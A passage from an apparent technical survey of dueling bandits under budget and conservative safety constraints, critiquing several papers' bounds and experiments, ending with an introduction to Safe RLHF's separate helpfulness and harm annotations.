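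Deb, Saha and Banerjee therefore measure regret against the best mixture, which is the solution of a linear program. Let p(i) and q(i) be the probabilities of showing option i first and second in a duel, s(i) its score and u(i) its average consumption. The program is to maximise

Σ p(i)s(i) + Σ q(i)s(i)

subject to

Σ p(i)u(i) + Σ q(i)u(i) ≤ B/T,

with one such constraint for each resource. Multiplying the best value by T gives the benchmark, OPT. Regret is OPT minus the total score of all the options the learner shows before play ends, counting both options in each duel in full. A plan that adapts as the budget runs down cannot beat OPT on average.

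There are two versions of the benchmark because there are two ways to score an option:

- **Condorcet benchmark.** The score is the option's probability of beating the Condorcet winner, so the winner itself scores ½.
- **Borda benchmark.** The score is the Borda score, or average win rate.

### Three settings and a small budget

The main negative result applies when the budget is too small to cover the informative duels. Here is the three-option example for the Condorcet benchmark, with numbers added. Setting S is strong and uses one unit of exposure each time the patient feels it. Settings M and N are mild and use none. There are two possible worlds.

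| Duel | Exposure used | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S against M | 1 | S wins 55% | S wins 60% |
| S against N | 1 | S wins 60% | S wins 55% |
| M against N | 0 | even | even |

S is the Condorcet winner in both worlds. In world 1, M scores 0.45 and N scores 0.40. In world 2, M scores 0.40 and N scores 0.45. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds (20,000 showings) and a budget of 20 units. The best plan uses S 20 times and the better mild setting the other 19,980 times, for a total score of 9,001.

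To follow this plan, the learner has to know which mild setting is better. Duels between M and N use none of the budget, but each setting is equally likely to win in both worlds, so even thousands of these duels provide no information. Duels involving S have different odds in the two worlds, but the budget allows only 20 of them. By the inequality of Garivier and colleagues, choosing correctly 95% of the time in both worlds would take at least 515. After 20, the chance of choosing correctly, averaged over the two worlds, is at most about 61%. Each showing of the wrong setting adds 0.05 to the regret, so the expected regret in at least one world is about 385 or more. A learner that paired M with N in every round, without trying to learn, would have a regret of about 500.

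In general, suppose S beats the better mild setting with probability ½ + ε and the worse one with probability ½ + 2ε. The learner needs on the order of 1/ε² duels with S to tell the two mild settings apart. With a much smaller budget, it loses about ε per round. With K options, the required budget is of order K/ε².

The constants in the published proof need correcting. Deb, Saha and Banerjee have the best plan show S against itself for B rounds, but each of those rounds uses 2 units, so the budget lasts only B/2 rounds. They also count one score per round after that, where their definition counts two. The correct optimum is

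OPT = T(1 − 2ε) + εB,

and the loss is about εT, roughly twice what they state. Neither slip changes the argument.

More importantly, regret in the example grows linearly only if the budget stays below a fixed number as T grows. The loss is εT, which is linear in T only if ε stays fixed, and a learner whose budget grows with T can detect smaller and smaller gaps. With a budget of B, the largest gap that stays hidden is of order 1/√B, so the example yields a loss of order T/√B. If the budget is √T, for instance, the loss is of order T^(3/4), which is large but not linear.

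### Why an ordinary bandit escapes

If the patient could give each mild setting a noisy numerical rating, the learner could compare M and N without ever using S. If the ratings were between 0 and 1 and their averages equalled the scores above, 2,000 readings of each setting would identify the better one with less than a 1% chance of error. The readings would use no exposure and add about 100 to the regret, and this amount would barely rise if treatment lasted ten times as long. The dueling version is hard because it defines an option's quality by its results against S, which the learner can observe only by using exposure on S.

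### What more structure can do

M and N tie with each other but have different chances of beating S, which is impossible under the Bradley–Terry model. This raises the question of how much structure the learner needs before the free duel becomes useful.

It is not enough to assume a total ordering, meaning a single ranking in which each option beats every option below it more than half the time. Suppose M beats N 55% of the time in both worlds, and the duels with S are as before. The ranking is then S, M, N in both worlds. But in world 2, N does better than M against S, so N has the higher Condorcet score even though it loses to M more often than not. The free duel has the same odds in both worlds, so the learner still cannot use it to work out which world it is in.

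Strong stochastic transitivity is the stronger condition that if i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. The new world 2 breaks this rule, because S beats M 60% of the time and M beats N, yet S beats N only 55% of the time. When the rule holds, the mild setting that wins the free duel more often has a Condorcet score at least as high as the other's.

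Deb, Saha and Banerjee's conclusion that the linear bound disappears under strong stochastic transitivity is too strong, because the rule fixes which option is favoured in the free duel but not by how much. With the duels against S as in the table, M could beat N 50.01% of the time in world 1, and N could beat M 50.01% of the time in world 2. Both worlds satisfy the rule, but detecting such a small edge would take over a hundred million duels, and the learner has only 10,000 rounds.

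The Bradley–Terry model does determine the size of the gap between M and N. If S beats M 55% of the time and N 60%, the model implies that M beats N 55.1% of the time. A thousand duels that use none of the budget would then identify the better mild setting with less than a 1% chance of error, adding about 50 to the regret. So if the model is right, the learner can escape this trap.

### The Borda version

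For the Borda benchmark, the option that uses budget in the example is the worst one, H (for harsh). M and N again use no budget and tie with each other, but M beats H 60% of the time and N beats H 55%. The Borda scores are 0.55 for M, 0.525 for N and 0.425 for H. The best plan shows M in every round and uses no budget. But to discover that M is better than N, the learner has to make the patient feel H, and it again needs on the order of 1/ε² duels to be sure.

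Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, found the same difficulty without a budget. The Borda winner may depend entirely on results against poor options, so a learner may have to keep showing options it already knows are bad. They proved that when preferences can change, regret must grow like K^(1/3)T^(2/3), while ordinary bandits can achieve √T. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves a T^(2/3) bound for fixed preferences too.

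A total ordering does not remove the budget bound in the Borda case, although Deb, Saha and Banerjee suggest that it might. Suppose M beats N 51% of the time in each of two possible worlds. In world 1, M beats H 60% of the time and N beats H 55% of the time, and in world 2 these two rates are swapped. The ranking is M, N, H in both worlds, but M has the higher Borda score in world 1 (0.555 against 0.52) and N has the higher one in world 2 (0.545 against 0.53). Strong stochastic transitivity rules out world 2, because M beats N and should therefore do at least as well as N against H. As before, this assumption would not help much if M and N were nearly tied.

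### The bound that structure cannot remove

Deb, Saha and Banerjee also state a weaker bound. They say that regret is linear if the budget is small relative to K/ε, even under strong stochastic transitivity, and that the same is true of ordinary bandits. In their example for the Condorcet benchmark, the three options consume 1, ε and 0 units of budget per use. Learning about the middle option takes about 1/ε² uses at ε units each, or about 1/ε units in total, and no assumption about preferences reduces the amount each use consumes.

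The reasoning about information is sound, but the example doesn't produce a linear loss. Each use of the middle option scores ε more than the free one and consumes ε of the budget, so each unit of budget adds at most one unit of score. A learner that always showed the free option would lose at most the budget B in total, and B is small by assumption. The Borda example has the same flaw.

A result from Badanidiyuru and colleagues makes the point more reliably. In their example every option gives the same reward, and one of them consumes the resource slightly more slowly than the rest. The learner cannot find it without spending the budget. They prove that with m options, regret in the worst case is at least of order

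OPT × √(m/B)

for any budget larger than m, even though the learner sees numerical rewards. The example should carry over to duels with little change. If all options tie, assumptions about preferences are no help in finding the cheapest.

When OPT is of order T, both bounds are of order T/√B for a fixed number of options, so a small budget can hurt ordinary bandits just as badly. Duels are different because the problem arises even when the learner knows exactly how much of the budget each option uses and is choosing between two options that use none.

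### Constrained D-EXP3

For larger budgets, Deb, Saha and Banerjee give an algorithm for the Borda benchmark. Deb and Saha (2023), in *Think Before You Duel*, an earlier version of the paper, call it Constrained D-EXP3, and the published version renames it Vigilant D-EXP3. It extends D-EXP3, the algorithm of Saha and colleagues, by adding a price for consumption. It keeps two sets of probabilities, one for the first option in each duel and one for the second, and allots half of the budget to each. In each round it does the following:

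1. **Draw the duel.** It draws the two options independently, then observes the winner and both consumptions.
2. **Estimate the Borda scores.** If the first option wins, its estimated score for the round is 1/(K × q₁ × q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities with which the algorithm drew the two options. If it loses, its estimate is 0. Every option that was not drawn first also gets 0.
3. **Estimate the consumptions.** It uses a similar correction for each option's consumption.
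4. **Combine them.** Each option's value for the round is its estimated score plus Z × λ × (B/2T − estimated consumption). The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of the resource, and Z is a scaling constant of order OPT/B.
5. **Update the probabilities.** Each option's new probability is proportional to e^(η × its total value so far), where η is a step size. The algorithm then mixes in a small share γ of uniform random choice.
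6. **Update the price.** λ rises when consumption runs above the allowance of B/2T per round and falls when it runs below.

The estimate in step 2 is very noisy. Suppose there are three options, and the algorithm had a 50% chance of drawing the first and a 20% chance of drawing its opponent. If the first option wins, its estimated score is 1/(3 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 3.3, although no true score exceeds 1. The estimate is still right on average, because dividing by the two probabilities makes up for how rarely each pairing is drawn. It estimates a shifted Borda score, which counts each option's comparison with itself as a coin flip. The shift doesn't change the order of the options.

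A more familiar approach, the main algorithm of Badanidiyuru and colleagues, fails here. It is optimistic in that it takes a high estimate of each option's reward and a low estimate of its consumption, then plays the option that appears to give the most reward for the budget it consumes. If it were used to pick both options in a duel, it would pick the same one twice, and the comparison would reveal nothing.

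The other approach is elimination, in which the learner drops options once they have clearly lost. But a Borda score is an average over all opponents, so after dropping an option the learner can no longer estimate the scores of those that remain. In the Borda example above, the learner would drop H first and lose the only evidence that distinguishes M from N. A budget is another reason to keep options that lose, because a mediocre option may use little enough of it to belong in the best mixture.

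The uniform share γ gives every option a chance of being chosen. It is of order T^(−1/3), so over T rounds the algorithm chooses at random about T^(2/3) times, and these choices include the harshest settings.

### What the regret bound promises

Deb, Saha and Banerjee prove that the algorithm's expected regret is at most of order

(OPT/B + 1) × (K log K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

up to further logarithmic factors. One step of the printed proof treats every score estimate as at most 1, which is wrong, as the 3.3 above shows. Saha and colleagues deal with the same problem by tying γ to the step size, and the same repair should work here.

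The theorem requires a budget of at least K/ε² or T^(3/4), whichever is larger, where ε is the smallest gap between Borda scores. (The paper writes this condition as an upper limit, but the surrounding text makes clear that it is a minimum.) The T^(3/4) term arises because setting Z requires knowing OPT, which the algorithm has to estimate during the first √T rounds if it isn't known in advance.

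Suppose the budget is T^(3/4) and OPT is of order T. Then OPT/B is T^(1/4), and the bound becomes

T^(1/4) × T^(2/3) = T^(11/12).

This grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero, but extremely slowly. Over a million rounds, T^(11/12) is about 316,000, or 0.32 per round, when no plan could score more than 2 per round. Getting the average down to 0.1 would take a trillion rounds, far more than a clinic could ever run. These figures leave out the constants and logarithms.

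A larger budget greatly improves the bound. If the budget is a fixed fraction of T, the bound is of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 over a million rounds, which matches the best possible rate for Borda regret with no budget limit. If the budget is only T^(2/3), the bound is meaningless because it allows regret of order T. For a budget of T^(3/4), the lower bounds described above rule out only regret below about T^(2/3), so the best achievable regret lies somewhere between T^(2/3) and T^(11/12).

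### Experiments

Deb, Saha and Banerjee compared their algorithm with two that ignore consumption. One was D-EXP3. The other was dueling Thompson sampling, which draws random win rates that fit the data so far and acts on them. They ran each algorithm 50 times on two problems:

- **An artificial problem** with six options, 2,000 rounds and a budget of 1,000.
- **A car problem** with ten cars, 5,000 rounds and a budget of 4,000. The preferences came from a survey in which two groups of 40 and 20 people compared cars by body type, transmission, engine size and fuel consumption.

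The researchers made up the consumption values in both problems. They tried three patterns, one in which a middling option used the least budget, one in which better options used more, and one in which no option used any. In the first two, the algorithms that ignored consumption scored more at first but soon ran out of budget, and Constrained D-EXP3 ended with a much higher score. In the third, Constrained D-EXP3 did about as well as D-EXP3, and Thompson sampling beat both.

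The size of the advantage reflects the test more than the algorithm. In the first pattern of the artificial problem, each use of the best option takes 0.9 units of the budget, and each use of the third best takes 0.1. The published win rates imply Borda scores of 0.572 and 0.502 for these two options. (The scores listed in the paper are all 0.1 too high.) These numbers determine the totals for some simple plans.

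| Plan | Rounds before play ends | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best option | 555 | about 635 |
| Options chosen uniformly at random | about 700 | about 700 |
| Always the cheap option | 2,000 | about 2,010 |
| Best mixture | 2,000 | about 2,060 |

Almost any method that found the low-consumption option would therefore score about three times as much as one that aimed for the best option. The best mixture uses the low-consumption option about 81% of the time. The experiments show, unsurprisingly, that tracking consumption matters, but they include no second method that tracks it, so they do not show that this algorithm does so especially well.

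### The unsolved Condorcet case

There is no matching algorithm for the Condorcet benchmark. An option's Condorcet score is its chance of beating the Condorcet winner, so the learner has to identify the winner before it can estimate any score. Each direct measurement of a score is also a comparison with the winner, which may use a lot of budget, like S in the first example. Elimination algorithms can find the winner when there is no budget limit. With a limit, they might discard the winner for using too much budget, and would then have no way to score the remaining options. Deb, Saha and Banerjee leave this problem open, along with a version of Thompson sampling that respects a budget. Two years later, Deb and colleagues still describe constraints as far less understood for preference feedback than for numerical rewards.

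The Bradley–Terry model may help, because it lets the learner work out an option's chance of beating S from a chain of duels that each use less of the budget, as long as some duels connect S to the rest. Neither version of *Think Before You Duel* assumes this model, so the paper's algorithm has to treat every pair of options as a separate unknown.

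## Staying close to a trusted baseline

A budget is useful only if someone can measure how much of it each option uses. Often the clinician can't measure this but has an old setting that the patient has used for years without trouble. The clinician could then let the learner experiment as long as the patient does nearly as well as on the old setting. Deb and colleagues make this a safety constraint that a learner can certify from comparisons, without ratings, sensors or safety labels. They start from an older method for learners that receive numerical rewards, and most of their work is replacing its safety test.

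### Conservative bandits

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to be more than 10% short of its usual revenue at any point. Suppose the current page earns 100 a day. Each day the company keeps that page, it earns 10 more than the 90 it needs, which it can save for experiments. After nine days it has saved 90, enough to try a new page for a day even if that page earns nothing.

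The company could save first, running the current page until its savings cover everything that a standard bandit algorithm might lose, and then switch to that algorithm. Wu and colleagues show that this strategy multiplies the regret by a factor that grows as α, the permitted shortfall, gets smaller. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, alternates between saving and exploring. It plays the option with the highest upper confidence bound if a pessimistic estimate of the balance would stay at or above zero, and the current page otherwise. Conservative UCB adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid some added regret in the worst case.

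Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the method to options described by features. Each option has a list of features x and an expected reward θ·x, where θ is unknown but the same for every option. Their algorithm, conservative linear UCB (CLUCB), keeps a set of values of θ that are compatible with the data. It plays the most promising option, called the candidate, only if

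known rewards from past baseline rounds + lowest plausible total for all candidates ≥ (1 − α) × the baseline's total.

The "lowest plausible total" is the smallest total reward, including the new candidate's, under any θ in the set. If the test fails, CLUCB plays the baseline. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and α is 0.1. After five baseline rounds the learner has earned 2.5, and it needs 2.7 after the sixth, so the candidate passes if its reward is at least 0.2 under every plausible θ.

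With high probability, CLUCB meets the constraint in every round. Its regret is the standard algorithm's regret, which is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that does not grow with T. In simulations with 100 options and four features, CLUCB always met the constraint, while the standard algorithm violated it in many of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small.

CLUCB assumes that the baseline's expected rewards are known, which is reasonable for a company with years of sales records. Kazerouni and colleagues also give a version that learns these rewards as it runs, but its regret bound has a larger constant term.

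### Why the same test fails with comparisons

One could apply CLUCB's test to a dueling bandit by fitting θ to the comparisons, using each pair's average utility as its reward, and changing nothing else. Deb and colleagues prove that this can give linear regret, even if the learner is given the baseline's exact utility in every round.

Their proof uses the earlier example, in which the fitting penalty sets an unknown constant to zero. Each round offers two settings, each with features (1, u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the true parameter is θ = (0.5, 0.225), so a setting's utility is 0.5 + 0.225u. The baseline is always the setting with the smaller u.

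The first feature cancels in every duel, so the parameter (0, 0.225) predicts the comparisons as well as the true parameter does and stays in the set of plausible values.

Under that parameter no setting has a utility above 0.225. The safety test has to allow for this possibility, which leads to the following accounts:

- The constraint requires at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 per round.
- A candidate pair counts for at most 0.225, so showing one reduces the certified balance by at least 0.225.
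- A baseline round counts at its known utility, which is at most 0.725, so it raises the balance by at most 0.0725.

The learner therefore needs at least three baseline rounds for every candidate, however long it runs. Each baseline round usually adds regret, because the other setting was better. Deb and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret is at least (1 − α)³/512 per round, or about 0.0014 here, which is small but never shrinks. Yet none of the pairs that the test rejects is unsafe, because the baseline is the worse of the two settings in every round and no pair can fall below it.

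Deb and colleagues point out that a different test would work on this example. If the learner knows the baseline's utility, it can write a candidate's utility as

baseline's utility + θ · (candidate's features − baseline's features),

and the unknown constant cancels in the difference. Their result therefore rules out the copied test, and does not show that conservative learning from comparisons is impossible.

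The repaired test still needs the baseline's absolute utility, and the meaning of "10% worse" depends on it. If the baseline has a utility of 0.5, the allowed loss is 0.05 per round. Adding 10 to every utility raises the allowed loss to 1.05 without changing any comparison.

### Scoring an option against the best one available

Deb and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the quantity they constrain. The preference score of an option is its probability of beating the best option available in that round, x*:

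s(x) = σ(f(x) − f(x*)).

The best option therefore scores ½.

| Utility gap below the best option | Preference score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 |

If the learner shows the pair x_i and y_i in round i, and b_i is the baseline, the constraint is that at every round t

Σ max{s(x_i), s(y_i)} ≥ (1 − α) Σ s(b_i),

with both sums running from round 1 to round t. Only the better option of each pair counts.

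A score 10% below the baseline's corresponds to a fairly small loss of utility. If the baseline is the best option, it scores 0.50, and a setting that scores 0.45 is 0.2 units worse. If the baseline scores 0.40, a setting that scores 0.36 is 0.17 units worse. For baselines far below the best option, the loss approaches 0.1 units.

### How MaxInP-BC chooses a duel

For utilities of the form f(x) = θ·x, Deb and colleagues adapt an algorithm called Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP), from *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020). MaxInP begins with a number of randomly chosen pairs. After that it shows the two options whose utility gap is most uncertain, among those that could still be the best. Both options may turn out to be poor. The conservative version, MaxInP-BC, drops the random start and works as follows in each round:

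1. **Fit the model.** It estimates θ from all the comparisons so far.
2. **Find the surviving options.** It discards an option if the data show, with high confidence, that another available option is better.
3. **Find the most informative pair.** Among the survivors, it picks the two whose utility gap is most uncertain. This is the candidate pair.
4. **Calculate the gap certificate, c.** This is twice the uncertainty about the candidate pair's gap, or B if that is smaller, where B is the largest utility gap that the model allows. With high probability, every survivor is within c of the best option.
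5. **Check the balance.** It shows the candidate pair if the safety balance would stay at or above zero.
6. **Otherwise, fall back.** It shows the baseline together with the survivor whose gap from the baseline is most uncertain.

Step 4 has a factor of two because an option survives only if its estimated gap below the best option is at most the uncertainty, and the true gap can exceed the estimate by up to the same amount. The certificate involves only gaps, so the unknown constant that made the copied test fail does not affect it.

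The learner then has to turn a utility gap into a score. The slope of the σ curve never exceeds ¼, so an option within c of the best one scores at least ½ − c/4. Showing the candidate pair therefore changes the balance by

½ − c/4 − (1 − α) × the baseline's score.

A fallback pair contains the baseline, so the better of its two options always scores at least as high as the baseline. The pair raises the balance by α × the baseline's score.

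Because the partner cannot make the round unsafe under this definition, the learner can choose the partner for the information it provides. The fallback duel is also relevant to the rejected pair, X and Y. If the learner is very unsure how X compares with Y, it must be at least half as unsure how one of them compares with the baseline, and the fallback picks the most uncertain such comparison.

### Several rounds worked through

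Suppose the baseline scores 0.4 in every round and α is 0.1, so the constraint requires 0.36 per round. A fallback adds 0.04 to the balance, and a candidate changes it by 0.14 − c/4, where c is the candidate's certificate. The balance starts at zero, so the first candidate is allowed only if its certificate is at most 0.56. The certificates below are invented, and they shrink much faster than real ones would.

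| Round | Certificate c | Balance if the candidate is shown | Pair shown | New balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.160 | Baseline and partner | 0.040 |
| 2 | 1.1 | −0.095 | Baseline and partner | 0.080 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.030 | Baseline and partner | 0.120 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.035 | Candidate | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −0.025 | Baseline and partner | 0.075 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.040 | Candidate | 0.040 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.055 | Candidate | 0.055 |

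In rounds 4 and 6 the learner uses some of its accumulated surplus on pairs that it cannot prove are good enough on their own. By round 7 the certificate is below 0.56, and showing the candidate adds to the surplus.

The bound of ½ − c/4 is tight for small gaps but loose for large ones. With c = 4 it gives a score of −0.5, although no score can be negative. Using σ(−c) instead would be just as safe, and Deb and colleagues derive that bound as a step towards their own. The limit for the first candidate would hardly change (0.575 instead of 0.56), but the learner could safely choose uncertain pairs sooner.

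### What the theorem promises

Deb and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, three things hold at once. The constraint is satisfied at every round, the number of fallbacks never exceeds a fixed limit, and the regret is of order

d√T/κ + Δd²/(κ²α²s²),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, Δ is the largest possible gap between the baseline and the best option, and s is the lowest score that the baseline can have. As before, κ is the slope of the σ curve at the largest gap allowed.

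The second term is the loss from being conservative, and it does not grow with T. Over T rounds, the sum of the certificates grows only like √T, because each duel reduces the uncertainty that produced them. The savings grow in proportion to T, so they eventually exceed any total the certificates could reach, and the learner never needs to fall back on the baseline again.

The limit on the number of fallbacks can be very large. If utilities can differ by up to 4, κ is about 0.018 and 1/κ² is about 3,200. With α = 0.1 and a baseline score of s = 0.4, 1/(α²s²) is 625. For a stimulator with three features, the limit is about 18 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Reducing the largest utility gap from 4 to 2 would cut this by a factor of about 35.

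The certificates are also very cautious. Even if the settings differed in only one feature, the certificate would need some 60,000 comparisons or more to fall to 0.56 with δ = 0.05. For more than the first thousand comparisons, it would stay at its ceiling of 4. Showing a candidate would then cost 0.86, and the learner would have to fall back to the baseline about 22 times for each candidate. A patient who compared two settings a day would need more than 80 years before the certificate became useful.

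Nobody knows how much of this performance loss is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues' lower bound applies to numerical rewards, and Deb and colleagues leave lower bounds for duels as an open problem.

### Knowing the baseline's score

The algorithm as described needs the baseline's exact score in every round. This requirement is demanding because the score measures how far the baseline falls short of the best available option, which the learner is still trying to identify.

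Deb and colleagues show that bounds on the baseline's score are enough. The learner uses the upper bound when it tests a candidate and the lower bound when it credits a fallback. In the extreme case, the only assumption is that the baseline is at most Δ below the best option, which puts the score between σ(−Δ) and ½. The theorem stays the same, but the learner becomes more cautious. In the worked example, if the score were known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.5, the first candidate would need a certificate of at most 0.2 instead of 0.56.

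The clinician would still have to supply Δ. The safe choice is the largest gap the model allows, but if that is 4, the baseline's score could be as low as 0.018. Each fallback would then add 0.0018 of slack instead of 0.04, and the theorem's limit on the number of fallbacks would be about 500 times as high.

Old records are of limited help in setting the bounds. Deb and colleagues warn that the bounds must cover the baseline's score in each round, given that round's options, which an interval for its average win rate does not do. They suggest that the learner could estimate the scores from its own fallback duels, which all involve the baseline, but leave this for future work.

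### Utilities that are not linear

The relief from a stimulator probably doesn't increase linearly with frequency. For more general utilities, Deb and colleagues offer a second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, which uses an online regression program to predict the outcome of each duel from the previous ones. They assume that the true utility function belongs to a known class, and that the program's total prediction error is never much larger than that of the best function in the class.

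A model that predicts duels well can still misjudge safety. In an example from the paper, X and Y tie with each other and both have a true score of 0.25, but the fitted model gives them 0.40, the same as the baseline. With α = ¼ the required score is 0.30, so the model wrongly counts X and Y as safe. Repeating the duel between X and Y would never reveal the mistake, because the model predicts that duel perfectly. Duels between X and the baseline would reveal it, because X would win a third of the time instead of the predicted half.

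BTIGW-BC therefore certifies the whole run instead of individual pairs. It draws options by inverse gap weighting, which gives an option the probability

1 / (K + γ × its estimated gap below the leader),

where K is the number of options and γ sets how strongly the algorithm favours the leader. The leader gets whatever probability remains. With four options, γ = 20 and estimated gaps of 0.1, 0.5 and 2, the probabilities are 17%, 7% and 2%, and the leader gets 74%. A candidate pair is two independent draws. A fallback is the baseline and one draw.

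This way of drawing options limits the total regret after t rounds to an amount G(t) that the learner can calculate in advance. The learner shows a candidate pair only if its credits are at least G(t)/4. Each candidate pair adds ½ − (1 − α) × the baseline's score to the credits, and each fallback adds α × the baseline's score, as before. A theorem similar to the one for linear utilities shows that the constraint holds at every round with high probability, the number of fallbacks is finite, and the regret grows more slowly than T if the program's excess prediction error does.

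The patient's answers affect only which options the learner draws, not when it falls back, because G(t) depends only on the round number and constants set beforehand. These constants are so large that, with four options, utilities that can differ by 4, a baseline score of 0.4, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner would show its first candidate only after more than 50 million fallbacks.

### Experiments

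Deb and colleagues ran both algorithms in simulations of 10,000 rounds, with 50 runs for each setting. They compared each with its unconstrained counterpart and with a learner that always chose the baseline. The safety ratio is the learner's total score divided by the baseline's, and it must stay at or above 1 − α.

| | Linear utilities | General utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Options per round | 50 | 40 |
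| Options better than the baseline | 14% | 10% |
| Required safety ratio | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest ratio, unconstrained | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Lowest ratio, conservative | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret, relative to unconstrained | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |

The unconstrained learners were below the required ratio for roughly the first 100 rounds in the linear case and the first 190 in the general-utility case. Always choosing the baseline was safe, but its regret was 3.5 times that of MaxInP-BC and 2.47 times that of BTIGW-BC. When Deb and colleagues varied α and the number of features, MaxInP-BC met the constraint in every setting and MaxInP violated it in all but the loosest. For general utilities, BTIGW-BC did as well as its unconstrained counterpart or better when the constraint was loose or there were only ten options.

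These results do not test the theorems, because Deb and colleagues reduced the confidence widths to make the algorithms usable. For MaxInP-BC, they multiplied the theoretical width by 0.05, which gave the lowest regret on separate runs of the values that met the constraint. A clinician would have no practice runs for choosing the multiplier. Deb and colleagues say that such multipliers fall outside the theory and that the safety they report is empirical.

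The safety ratios are also averages over the 50 runs, so a ratio of 0.991, though well above 0.95, does not rule out a violation in an individual run. The simulated users answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and the utilities came from the class the algorithm assumed.

Both conservative learners were more cautious than the constraint required. MaxInP-BC used less than a fifth of its 5% allowance at its lowest point, and BTIGW-BC never fell below the baseline. Some of the extra regret may therefore come from loose certificates rather than the constraint itself.

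### What the constraint permits

Scoring only the better of the two options is the most questionable part of the definition. Suppose a fallback pairs the old setting, which scores 0.4, with a partner that scores 0.02. The round counts as fully safe, even though the patient experiences both settings. The partner is chosen from the options not yet eliminated, which in later rounds must all be close to the best option. At the start, however, no option has been eliminated, so the partner can score this low.

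Deb and colleagues give two reasons for this definition. First, people who use recommender systems or language models lose trust when both options are bad, but can ignore a bad option next to a good one. Second, the definition makes every pair that contains the baseline safe, so the learner can keep learning when it falls back on the baseline.

For linear utilities, the second reason is weaker than it looks. The gap certificate covers every survivor, so *both* options in an accepted candidate pair score at least ½ − c/4. If the fallback showed the baseline twice, both of its options would score 0.4, and the balance would still rise by 0.04. A learner with this fallback would satisfy the constraint even with the worse option's score in place of the better one's. It would learn nothing from its fallbacks, but CLUCB also ignores the results of its baseline rounds, and its constraint adds only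 a constant to its regret. The balance eventually grows large enough to allow a candidate pair, and the learner learns from that. This version would suit the clinic better, and although Deb and colleagues don't discuss it, their argument for a finite number of fallbacks carries over to it with small changes.

A constraint on the total over rounds lets safe rounds offset unsafe ones, a problem that Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) describe in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*. With a baseline score of 0.4 and α = 0.1, nine rounds at the baseline's level exceed the required total by 0.36, which is enough to allow a tenth in which both options are terrible. If each round involves a different patient, the constraint allows good treatment of nine patients to offset harm to the tenth.

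The score also flattens out for very bad options. An option 4 units below the best scores 0.018, and one 8 units below scores 0.0003. The second could be far more harmful, but choosing it instead of the first barely lowers the learner's score.

### Requiring safety in every round

A stricter constraint would apply to each round separately. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) introduced such a constraint for numerical rewards, and *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) improved on its results. The second paper gives the example of a clinical trial, where each patient's expected outcome should be close to that of the usual treatment, however well other patients do.

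Under this rule, the learner cannot use reward from earlier rounds to offset a risky choice, so its fallback has to be both safe and informative. Khezeli and Bitar add a small random change to the baseline, for example by moving each stimulator parameter slightly from its old value. The change is too small to push the reward below the limit, but the learner can still see how the reward varies. Moradipari and colleagues use the same fallback and prove that their algorithm needs it only about log T times, compared with √T in the earlier analysis. Their regret is still of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

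Later work on this constraint also uses numerical rewards and assumes that the learner knows the baseline's reward. Examples are *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026). Deb and colleagues leave the version for duels open. Its difficulty depends on whether one or both options in a duel must be good enough.

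| | The better option must qualify | Both options must qualify |
|---|---|---|
| On the running total | MaxInP-BC | Same test, with the baseline shown twice as the fallback |
| In every round | Show the candidate only if its own certificate is small enough | Compare the baseline with settings very close to it |

Deb and colleagues prove only the top left entry, but for linear utilities the bottom left one appears to follow from the same lemmas. The learner would drop the balance and show a candidate only if its certificate was small enough (at most 0.56 in the worked example). Every fallback qualifies by itself because it contains the baseline. Each rejected candidate has a large certificate, and the informative fallback then reduces the uncertainty behind it, so the number of fallbacks should grow only with powers of log T. This shortcut is not available for BTIGW-BC, which has no certificate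 for a single pair.

A cautious clinician would want the bottom right entry, which is much harder. At the start the learner can show only the baseline twice, which teaches it nothing, and it has built up no surplus over the baseline to offset a worse choice. Following Khezeli and Bitar, it could compare the baseline with a setting very close to it. If utility is linear and can vary by at most 4, a setting about 4% of the way from the baseline to any other setting is at most about 0.17 units worse, which is within the 10% allowance. But the information in a duel shrinks with the square of the distance between the two settings, so the learner would need roughly 550 times as many duels as it would to compare the baseline with the other setting directly.

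## Training language models with a reward model and a cost model

A language model can write too many different responses for its developers to test each one against a safety limit. They train a reward model to score responses for helpfulness and a cost model to score them for harm, then adjust the language model to produce responses that score high on helpfulness while keeping harm scores under a limit. Both scoring models learn largely from comparisons, so the harm score has no meaningful zero unless the developers supply one.

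Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced this approach, and most later methods change one part of their procedure.

### Separate judgments of help and harm

If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the instruction better than a refusal does, but it is also more harmful. An annotator who hears only "which response is better?" has to trade help against harm privately, and nobody can recover the trade-off from the answer. Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers for three judgments:

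1. Is each response safe? It counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm.
2. Which of the two responses is more helpful, ignoring harm?
3. Which is more harmful, ignoring help?

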